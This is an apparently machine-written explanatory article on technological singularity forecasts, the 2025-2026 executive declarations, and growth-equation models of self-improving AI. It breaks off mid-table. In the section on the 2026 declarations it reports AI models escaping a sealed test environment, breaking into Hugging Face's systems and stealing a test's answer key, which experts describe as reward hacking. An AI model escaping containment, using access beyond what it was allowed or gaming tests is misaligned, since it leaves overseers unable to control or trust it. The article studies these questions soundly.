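# The Technological Singularity and Total Digitalisation: How Credible Are the Forecasts for the Next 20 to 30 Years?

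## What the singularity and total digitalisation forecasts say

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change so fast that people can no longer foresee or control it. Writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and popular forecasts usually place it within the next two or three decades. Many of these forecasts also include total digitalisation, in which payments, records, services and work become almost completely digital. In the boldest version, human minds become digital too. In 2026 the heads of several technology companies declared that the singularity had already begun.

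### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The term "singularity" goes back to the mathematician and computing pioneer John von Neumann, though only at second hand. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his late friend, recalled a conversation about how technology was progressing ever faster and changing human life. These changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their known form. The wording is Ulam's, and it takes up one sentence in a long account of von Neumann's mathematics. Ulam gave no date for the event and did not mention thinking machines.

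The machines came from a separate line of thought. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. The British statistician Irving John Good described a mechanism for this in 1959 and gave it its lasting form in a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument itself takes only a few lines:

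1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make.

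Most of the dispute since then concerns the fourth step. Good considered the explosion unquestionable, but his premises don't specify how fast machines would improve. Each generation might bring a smaller improvement than the last, or take longer to build, in which case machine intelligence would rise for a while and then level off. The argument also starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, so it doesn't help predict when someone will build one.

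Elsewhere in the paper, Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century, a view quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). In the same quotation, he says the machine is the last necessary invention only if it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that popular retellings often omit.

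Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction author, wrote his essay for a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. It combined von Neumann's term with Good's mechanism. In the abstract, Vinge predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly after. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave a more exact range in the body of the essay, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

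Vinge based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He described four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected whichever came first to speed up progress and produce still more intelligent successors on a shorter timescale. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that technical progress without it would bring only a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed.

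In the same essay, Vinge described how his forecast could fail. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw processing power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that a single neuron computes far more than people generally believed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If the second group were right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might flatten in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work that sustained it, and the singularity might never come.

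Ray Kurzweil, an American computer scientist and futurist, popularised the term in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* gives his forecasts as human-level machine intelligence around 2029 and a merging of human and machine intelligence around 2045. Kahn's *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) recounts that Kurzweil expected people to escape the limits of their bodies and brains through nanotechnology and direct connections between brain and computer. Vinge's date of 2030 refers to the first superhuman intelligence and Kurzweil's 2045 to the merging of people and machines, so they are not early and late estimates of the same event.

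### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity". The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* quotes its central claim, that humanity is "past the event horizon" and "the takeoff has started". Altman also predicted that AI systems would produce new scientific insights by 2026 and that robots doing physical work would be commonplace by 2027. He was more guarded about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. He described a "larval version" of it, which, as Shivam points out, he distinguished from a system that rewrites its own code without human help.

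By July 2026 Altman had dropped the guarded wording, telling the *Relentless* podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk, who heads a rival AI company, had made the same declaration in January, according to Kahn, and he repeated it on X on 22 July. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used the word more loosely, placing humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made a different claim in March, that machines had effectively reached human-level general intelligence.

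Altman spoke days after OpenAI disclosed a security breach, which affected how people heard him. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI, took the breach as evidence that AI had slipped from human control, and agreed with Altman. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, saw it as reward hacking, in which the models pursued the high score their testers had set as a goal, but in a way the testers had not intended. Shivam reports both views, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's fits the reported facts better. Stealing the answer key to a test shows worrying skill and persistence, but it does not show that a model can design a better one.

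Several researchers rejected Altman's claim. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman himself believed it, since Altman had recently said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement and thought that people living through such a transition might be unable to tell when they had entered it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he went through the usual definitions and found that none had been met.

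On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, defines the singularity as a future in which AI drastically speeds up scientific and technical progress, until people find it hard to keep up. He believes that 2026 brought convincing evidence of its beginning, and cites AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. But he introduces these as "the first signs" that AI systems may be capable of science at the frontier, which is a much weaker claim than his title's, that the singularity has begun. A handful of striking discoveries can show that AI has become useful to scientists, but faster progress across science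 as a whole would have to appear in many fields and over several years.

Altman, Musk and Clark also all have a stake in the answer. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg rightly notes that Altman runs a company that builds and sells the systems he is judging, so his claims need stronger evidence, though he could still be right.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Much of this disagreement comes from the word, which has at least three meanings.

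The oldest meaning of the singularity is a loss of predictability. Ulam's sentence uses it this way, as does Vinge's description of a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The newsletter Telling the Future explains the comparison with physics. At the singularity of a black hole, the equations that describe spacetime stop making sense, much like division by zero in arithmetic, and an outside observer cannot see what happens there. In this sense, the singularity is partly a limit on what forecasters can foresee. A war or a new weapon could bring it about, as could AI, and it is hard to test because people have always predicted the future badly.

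The next meaning is Good's intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define it as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. A more measurable definition is an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that produces years of advances in months or less. Researchers can look for it in data on how fast AI improves and how much of the work people still do. An intelligence explosion differs from recursive self-improvement, which requires only that AI systems help to build their successors. For example, a company's programmers may use AI to write most of their code while its models improve at the same speed as before.

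Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. For example, one divided by the number of years left until 2045 is 0.1 in 2035, 1 in 2044 and 10 about five weeks before the date, and it has no finite value in 2045. A quantity that grows exponentially, such as one that doubles every year, becomes enormous but remains finite on every date. Altman has described AI as moving along an exponential curve with no single tipping point, and such a curve contains no singularity in the mathematical sense. Nothing in the physical world can reach infinity, so the most one can conclude from a model that does so in 2045 is that its assumptions must fail before then.

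Kurzweil's merger of people with machines is arguably a fourth meaning. People have since come to use "the singularity" in a fifth sense, for any period of very rapid technical change. The executives are probably right in that sense, but the decades that brought electricity, cars and the telephone could also count as singularities.

### Total digitalisation

"Total digitalisation" has no standard definition and no founding text comparable to Good's or Vinge's. The working definition given at the start covers two very different things. The first is the administrative and commercial process of moving payments, records, services and work into digital form, which has been under way for decades with ordinary software. The second, moving human minds into digital form, would require neuroscience advanced enough to read out, and perhaps reproduce, what a person thinks and remembers.

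Writers on the singularity have linked it to digitalisation from early on. Vinge saw digitalisation as a cause: he thought the worldwide internet was progressing fastest of all the ways to combine people with machines, and that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He added that if networks spread into embedded devices everywhere, it might seem as if all human artefacts had suddenly woken up. Thirty years on, billions of people carry networked devices, but the global network has shown no sign of waking up, and companies deliberately trained the AI systems that impress people today.

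A more recent example reverses the inference, going from digital business data to the singularity. In August 2026 Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the online payments company Stripe, wrote to their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. Stripe told Kahn that since January, company formations through its incorporation service had more than doubled, new sign-ups had risen 50% on the year before, and the median new business was earning 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. These changes are large, but they are in the number and income of firms that sell online, as seen by a company that serves such firms. Kahn also cites an analysis of US census data that found 20% more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. The analysts credited AI tools that let one person do the work of several. This is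 evidence about how people start businesses, but it doesn't show whether AI is speeding up AI research.

Kurzweil links the singularity to the strongest version of total digitalisation, because in his account the digital world eventually includes the mind. Musk and Altman have both spoken of an eventual need for people to merge with computers, which they see as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. Popular articles mix these ideas together. The Vesti.bg article covers Altman's podcast, job losses, rogue software agents, Kurzweil's 2045 and the dexterity of robots. It treats most of these topics soberly, but a reader could easily conclude that they are parts of a single forecast that must be accepted or rejected as a whole.

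### Five claims and how to test them

The forecasts contain at least five separate claims, and weighing them requires a few more terms.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to what Good called ultraintelligence. Vinge observed that speed alone might not produce it, since a dog's mind that ran at high speed for a thousand years might still never arrive at a human insight. Forecasters set different thresholds for AGI, and small differences in wording matter. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* reports Altman's earlier forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence across most fields by 2030, while Vesti.bg reports the same forecast as covering all fields. A system that surpassed lawyers and programmers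 but could not run a kitchen or manage a difficult employee might satisfy the first version but would not satisfy the second.

Many forecasts come from groups and are usually summarised by the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people expect AGI in 2030, 2034, 2045, 2070 and never, the median is 2045, which doesn't show that one of them expects it within a few years and another rules it out. An individual's median forecast is the year by which that person thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and a 50% chance of happening later or never.

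Explosive economic growth usually means growth of world output at 30% a year or more, about ten times today's rate. Output would then double in less than three years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that superhuman machines would make it double even faster, at least every quarter. He based this on the farming and industrial revolutions, each of which made the economy double many times more quickly than before, and assumed a comparable jump. Forecasts from inside the AI industry can be more modest than their language suggests. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports a scenario, which Anthropic's economists present as extreme, in which the American economy grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is a little over 9% a year, a rate the United States has seldom reached but less than a third of the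 usual threshold for explosive growth.

The table lists the five claims and their best-known advocates. The tests in the last column are deliberately plain, so that it is clear which outcomes would show a claim to be wrong.

| Claim | Who makes it | Date | What would count as its coming true |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches people at most cognitive work | Kurzweil; Altman; Huang | 2029; 2030; already, according to Huang in March 2026 | AI systems do the work of most desk-based occupations as well as skilled people, with no more supervision than a colleague needs |
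| AI research accelerates itself | Good; Vinge; Altman | Before 2001; between 2005 and 2030; begun by June 2025 in "larval" form | AI does most AI research while the human share falls, and years of progress take months |
| The economy grows explosively | Hanson; in a much weaker form, Anthropic's economists | No fixed date, but after superhuman AI; 2030 | World output grows by about 30% a year or more, for several years running |
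| Daily life becomes almost wholly digital | Popular forecasts, with no single author | Usually the next 20 to 30 years | Statistics show nearly all payments, records, services and work in digital form, and hardly anyone offline |
| Minds merge with machines or people copy them | Kurzweil; Musk and Altman | 2045; no date | Healthy people think measurably better with an implant than without one, or a computer copy of a brain has that person's memories and abilities |

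The second claim is the hardest to check from outside, because the work happens inside a few companies. Vesti.bg describes the evidence that would settle it: AI takes over most of the research cycle with less and less human input, gains in one field carry over to others, and each generation helps build a substantially stronger successor more quickly than the last. No current benchmark tracks that process.

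The claims can also come true in many combinations. A country could abolish cash and paper records with software from the 1990s, and an intelligence explosion could begin in a few data centres while people nearby still pay in cash. AI might become superb at AI research, which is largely writing and testing code, but remain mediocre at most other jobs, in which case the second claim would come true before the first. Economic growth depends on factories, power stations and building permits as well as software, so it might stay well below 30% even after AGI arrives. Copying a mind depends on discoveries about living brains. Superintelligent machines might speed up those discoveries, but today's progress in chatbots is very little evidence of whether a brain can be copied at all.

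## Mathematical models of self-improving AI

Good's argument left open how fast AI would improve. Since the 1980s, computer scientists and economists have tried to work this out with equations in which the capability of AI systems affects how fast that capability grows. The equations can show under what conditions self-improvement would accelerate or fade, but they cannot produce a date without data.

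### The standard model

Several recent models start from a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how researchers have adapted it to AI. Let A stand for the capability of AI systems and L for the research labour that goes into improving them. The speed at which A rises, written dA/dt, is then

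dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the pace of research changes when more researchers work at the same time. Jones took it to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and lose time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, for example, a team has to be four times as large to work twice as fast.

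The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount to A every year. If it raises A from 1 to 2 in the first year, it needs two more years to reach 4 and another four to reach 8. Jones therefore attributed the exponential growth of technology to a growing population, which supplied ever more researchers.

Full automation changes the labour term. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let C be the compute (computing power) that runs them. Modellers often take A to be the efficiency of the software, so that doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research. L then equals C × A. If C stays fixed, the equation becomes

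dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β

where the constant c combines δ with the fixed compute.

Each doubling of A now has two opposite effects on the percentage growth rate. The extra AI labour multiplies the rate by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, the next doubling takes less time than the last. Researchers usually express the comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, and the threshold is r = 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which also has its threshold at 1.)

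The table applies this rule to three values of λ, with β at 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months in every case.

| λ | r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.61 | 5.9 months | 13.3 months | 51 months | almost 17 years |
| 1.01 | 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 3.4 months | 1.5 months | 0.4 months | 17.7 months |

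When r is 0.61, A keeps rising but ever more slowly. When r is 1, A grows exponentially. When r is 1.39, the first ten doublings take 17.7 months and infinitely many take only 19 months, because the later ones are so short that they add almost nothing. A therefore reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth. Researchers have fitted curves of the same shape to the long-run history of population and economic output.

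This kind of model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which may differ from an explosion in intelligence. For example, a million copies of a mediocre mathematician may never find a proof that one great mathematician would. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But he also points out that even unlimited efficiency might leave AI systems weak at tasks whose results are hard to score automatically.

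### Solomonoff's and Moravec's examples

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the theory of machine learning, described the accelerating case in 1985. Ord gives a simplified version of his example. Suppose that computers double in speed in two years, and that AI systems do the design work. After that first doubling the AI designers work twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

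2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In this example, speed becomes infinite after four years. It assumes that λ is 1 and β is 0 in the standard model, so progress rises in proportion to research labour and ideas never get harder to find. The AI systems would also have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in about 34 hours for the tenth doubling and two minutes for the twentieth.

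Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) assumes that computing costs halve every four years and adds a yearly budget for AI computers. If one year's budget would buy, at constant prices, the capacity of the whole human community of computer scientists, his equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. A tenth of that budget gives 11.11 years, and a hundredth gives 21.51. A hundredfold cut in spending makes the wait less than five times as long because computing costs keep falling. Solomonoff wrote that infinite results usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he instead expected the scientific community to grow by a factor of at least 100.

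In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) reached a similar result with a shorter derivation. He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a constant factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the long-observed regular doubling of what a chip can do. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their own speed, the equation has a singularity.

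Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then examined how strong the feedback has to be. He wrote the exponent as (n+1)/n, so that ε is 1/n, and found that the curve reaches infinity at time n. It does so after one unit of time if the exponent is 2, after ten if it is 1.1 and after a hundred if it is 1.01, but never if it is exactly 1. When the exponent is close to 1, a small error in it can therefore move the date by decades or remove it altogether.

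Moravec's simple equations drew objections at once. *Re: Hans Moravec*, a 1999 mailing-list message, quotes Hal Finney, who doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. The message adds that such exercises try to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. The standard model partly addresses this criticism by quantifying both of Finney's effects with λ and β, but its conclusion then depends on these two parameters, which are hard to measure.

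### A worked example from 2026

A recent calculation shows how the equation turns such numbers into a date. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the central estimates in a working paper that Chan and colleagues published in September 2026. The difference, ε, is 0.39. Li and colleagues also assume that A starts out growing at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant. The date follows in three steps:

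1. A quantity that doubles every 4.5 months grows at a rate of ln 2 / 4.5 = 0.154 per month, where ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693.
2. Solving the growth equation shows that A reaches infinity after 1 / (ε × initial growth rate).
3. With these values, that is 1 / (0.39 × 0.154), or 16.65 months.

The result depends on what "a 4.5-month doubling" means. Growth accelerates from the first day, so A doubles after 3.94 months in this calculation. If the first doubling has to take the full 4.5 months, A becomes infinite after 19 months, as in the table above. The difference of more than two months comes purely from the choice of convention.

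The value of λ matters far more. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would work about 2.6 times as fast, but Jones assumed that doubling a team could at most double its speed, which limits λ to 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and there would be no singularity. Anyone who accepts the usual reasoning about duplicated work therefore has reason to doubt the premise of the example.

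Li and colleagues state that their numbers illustrate theorems and are not forecasts, so the 16.65-month result does not predict a date. The calculation assumes that AI research is already fully automated and that both exponents stay constant forever. It also leaves out shortages of data and of compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies how far extra AI labour could make up for scarce compute.

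### Why generation time matters

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so as soon as A rises slightly, the better AI systems start working on the next improvement. But developers work in rounds. They try an idea, train a model, test it and deploy it, and only then can the new model help with the next round. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of population growth and nuclear chain reactions.

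If every round includes a training run of about three months that nobody can shorten, only four rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A remains finite on every date, however large the improvements are.

Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, a system that starts at 1 and adds the square of its current level every three months would reach 2 after three months, 6 after six, 42 after nine and 1,806 after a year. After 18 months it would have passed 10 trillion. If the system followed the same rule continuously rather than in steps, its level would become infinite after three months.

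Doubling times can hide this difference. In the fourth round of the example, A doubles about every 17 days on average, and in the fifth about every eight days. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that a singularity was near, even though every round still takes three months.

Singular growth requires the rounds to get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps. If the first round takes three months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take six months. If instead the second, third and fourth rounds take a half, a third and a quarter as long as the first, and so on, the rounds still shrink towards zero, but too slowly. The first 10,000 take nearly two and a half years, and the total keeps growing without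 limit.

Ord proves that growth in rounds is singular exactly when the Zeno condition holds and A eventually passes every finite level. The size of each improvement matters surprisingly little. Adding 1 to A in every round is enough if the rounds shorten fast enough. If they don't, even astronomically large improvements won't produce singular growth.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, and designing a better main training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and organises its work, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research, so Ord expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Robots would also need time to build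 chip factories, however good their software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* likewise gives the feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production their own time lags.

Ord thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would go through several phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential progress. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds become shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than before, provided that each round still improves A by the same percentage. Later, growth slows as A approaches a ceiling.

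Even a continuous model can produce growth that is faster than exponential but not singular. If dA/dt equals A multiplied by its own logarithm, A eventually overtakes any exponential curve but always remains finite. Kurzweil preferred an equation of this form in 2003 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Ord considers this only a narrow possibility in continuous models, but he regards growth without a singularity as the default when growth happens in rounds.

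This finding does not rule out an intelligence explosion, which requires years of progress in months but not growth towards infinity. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster and then stops accelerating it. The progress curve would keep the same shape, but each year would bring a decade's worth of advances, with many of the same dangers.

### Delays and diverted effort

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which progress is continuous but new systems take time to enter service. The research labour available today depends on how good AI systems were some months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on how good they are now. With a fixed delay of three months, the systems that will do the next three months of research already exist. Their capability is finite, so they can produce only a finite improvement in that time.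 The same is true of every later three-month period. A fixed delay of any length, even a day, therefore prevents A from reaching infinity, whatever the value of r.

Growth would still be extraordinarily fast if r were above 1. With r at 1.39 and a three-month delay, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that stage, if A had already doubled 20 times, it would double about 20 more times in the next 6.4 months.

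The proof assumes that no improvement takes effect until it is deployed. Li and colleagues note that it does not cover a system with an extra feedback channel that works instantly, such as an AI that could improve its own research ability during a training run. Ord's argument that gains from scaffolds are short-lived suggests that such a channel would soon stop producing gains, but he presents this argument as a judgement rather than a proof.

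Developers could also deliberately slow the loop by moving some of the AI workforce from improving capabilities to safety work. In the continuous model without delays, moving a constant share only postpones the singularity. For example, at λ = 1.40, moving half the workforce extends the wait from 16.65 months to about 44, or about 2.6 times as long. To prevent the singularity, the share must keep rising with capability. Li and colleagues calculate that it must reach 47% when A is ten times its starting level and 85% when A is a thousand times that level.

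Such a policy would not guarantee safety. In one of their examples, the ability to oversee AI systems falls ever further behind capability, even though the share of labour devoted to oversight approaches 100% and capability grows only exponentially. This happens because oversight research in the example yields lower returns than capability research. Whether that is true of real safety research is an open empirical question.

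### A spread of dates and a late warning

The growth equation gives a single date because it leaves out chance. Li and colleagues add chance by having improvements arrive at random times, more often as A rises. The threshold stays at r = 1, but the model now gives a range of possible dates, and the width of that range depends on whether progress comes in many small steps or a few large ones. The table gives their results for the example with ε = 0.39. The last two columns concern an observer trying to tell whether progress is accelerating.

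| Size of each improvement | Average time to infinity | Range that contains 90% of cases | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average time left by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | 130 | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 30 | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 9 | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 5 | 0.3 months |

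In this model, a forecaster's likely error would stay the same percentage of the time left as the date approached, whether 12 months or two remained.

Uncertainty about r has an even larger effect than chance. Li and colleagues built an illustrative distribution from a wide published range for r, and in it r has a 74% probability of being above 1. In that case, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because r may be so close to 1 that acceleration takes almost for ever to become noticeable.

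Acceleration is also hard to tell from steady growth at the start. For small improvements, Li and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number, n, that an observer has to see before deciding:

n ≈ (12 × z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

z depends on how often the observer is allowed to be wrong, and is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error in each direction. The quantity ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next. It equals ε × ln(1 + h), where h is the size of an improvement.

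For improvements of 10%, h is 0.1 and ln(1.1) is 0.0953, so ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953 = 0.0372. The numerator is the cube root of 12 × 2.706, which is 3.19, and the denominator is 0.0372^(2/3), or 0.111. The formula gives about 28.6 improvements, and an exact calculation gives 30. So many are needed because each wait is on average less than 4% shorter than the one before, while individual waits vary randomly by about as much as their average length.

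The thirtieth improvement arrives after an average of 11.4 months, when A is about 17 times its starting level. An average of 5.6 months then remain. If progress came in doublings, the observer would wait 17.3 months and then have less than two months left.

Even this test is easier than the real task, because the observer sees every improvement, knows how often improvements arrived at the start and knows exactly what degree of acceleration to look for. Real observers see model releases, papers and company announcements, and have to guess how much each one matters. On 6 October 2026, for example, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, and three were removed a day later because of a sign error. Li and colleagues warn against treating such a total as the number of independent breakthroughs. It would be harder still to say how many of the manuscripts improved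 the next AI system.

### Conditions and ceilings

The threshold r = 1 rests on the assumption that returns stay the same at every level of A, which there is no good reason to expect. Ord shows that without this assumption, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity, because the outcome depends on returns at levels that nobody has reached. A measured r above 1 would still be evidence for acceleration, and one below 1 evidence against it. But the mathematics only establishes what would follow from such values. Data are needed to determine whether real AI research has them and how short its rounds can become.

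Physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Ord lists several other limits that could stop the rise much earlier. The training data may lack skills that people rarely put into words, or the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm of some other kind. Silicon chips may reach their limit well before computing itself does. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin as the standard model describes but end with systems only moderately better than those that started it.

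Some measures of performance can also become infinite without intelligence becoming unlimited. For example, engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a system improves until it never makes a mistake at one kind of task, that time becomes infinite, but its success rate on that task is 100%, and it may still be unable to do anything else.

Whether an explosion would start and how far it would go are thus separate questions. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a probability of about 60% that one would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% for more than ten years of progress in that time, but they call these figures guesses. Any such estimate has to assume how much further AI software can improve, and the standard growth equation has no term for a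 ceiling.

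## Estimates of whether AI research can accelerate itself

In the standard growth equation, progress accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Researchers have estimated r from the history of AI research, and most of their central estimates exceed 1. These estimates apply to a future in which AI does all the research and nothing else runs short. Two calculations from 2026 instead estimate how strong the self-improvement loop already is, and both put it below the threshold for acceleration.

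### How researchers estimate r

If research effort in a field doubles three times while the efficiency of its software doubles four times, both at steady rates, then r is 4/3, or about 1.33. In the growth equation, steady progress requires λ times the growth rate of research effort to equal β times the growth rate of efficiency, so r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

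Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) applied this idea to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They wrote it for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They measured efficiency by the compute an algorithm needs to reach a given performance. For example, a language model built in 2025 might need about a third of the training compute that an equally good one needed in 2024. They measured research effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scientific literature.

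The researchers had only one average growth rate of efficiency for each subfield, not a series of yearly values. They therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of possible values and gives more weight to those that reproduce the observed trend. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting central estimates of r as 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% credible interval (the range that contains r with 90% probability) of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two subfields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress would fade.

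Paper counts are an imperfect measure of research effort. A count of language papers leaves out the computer vision work that produced residual connections, an important technique now used in language models. Research effort across a wider area probably grew more slowly, in which case the true r would be higher. Paper counts also leave out people who train models without publishing.

For language models, Ho and Whitfill therefore proposed a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year, compute at 1.3 and software efficiency at 1.1, which means that they multiplied by about 2.3, 3.7 and 3.0 every year. Compute took up an estimated 59% to 75% of research spending, so Ho and Whitfill gave it a weight of 0.67. If staff have the remaining weight of 0.33, then

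r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

This is just below the threshold, but it depends heavily on how fast software has improved. Chan and colleagues use a newer estimate, in which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a continuous growth rate of about 1.85 a year. With this rate, the same formula gives an r of 1.6.

### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues are 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged the central estimates for the three subfields and obtained λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They then assumed that AI does all AI research, that r stays constant and that nothing else limits progress. Under these assumptions, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start after some 8.5 doublings,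 or about 17 months.

Progress would reach the tenfold pace only at the end of the 17 months, and the average pace over the period would be much lower. At the original pace, the same 8.5 doublings would take 38 months instead of 17. The 17 months also begin only once AI has taken over all the research.

The estimate of λ exceeds 1, the upper limit in Jones's growth theory. Chan and colleagues do not defend that value. Ho and Whitfill call it unrealistic and explain that the data are too thin to estimate λ and β separately. They hope the ratio of the two is more reliable. It might be, because the steady-growth formula contains only the ratio, so halving both numbers would fit the same history equally well.

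If λ is at most 1, β must also be lower to keep the ratio at the estimated 1.39. The table shows how this changes the timetable if the first doubling still takes 4.5 months.

| λ | β | r | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 months |
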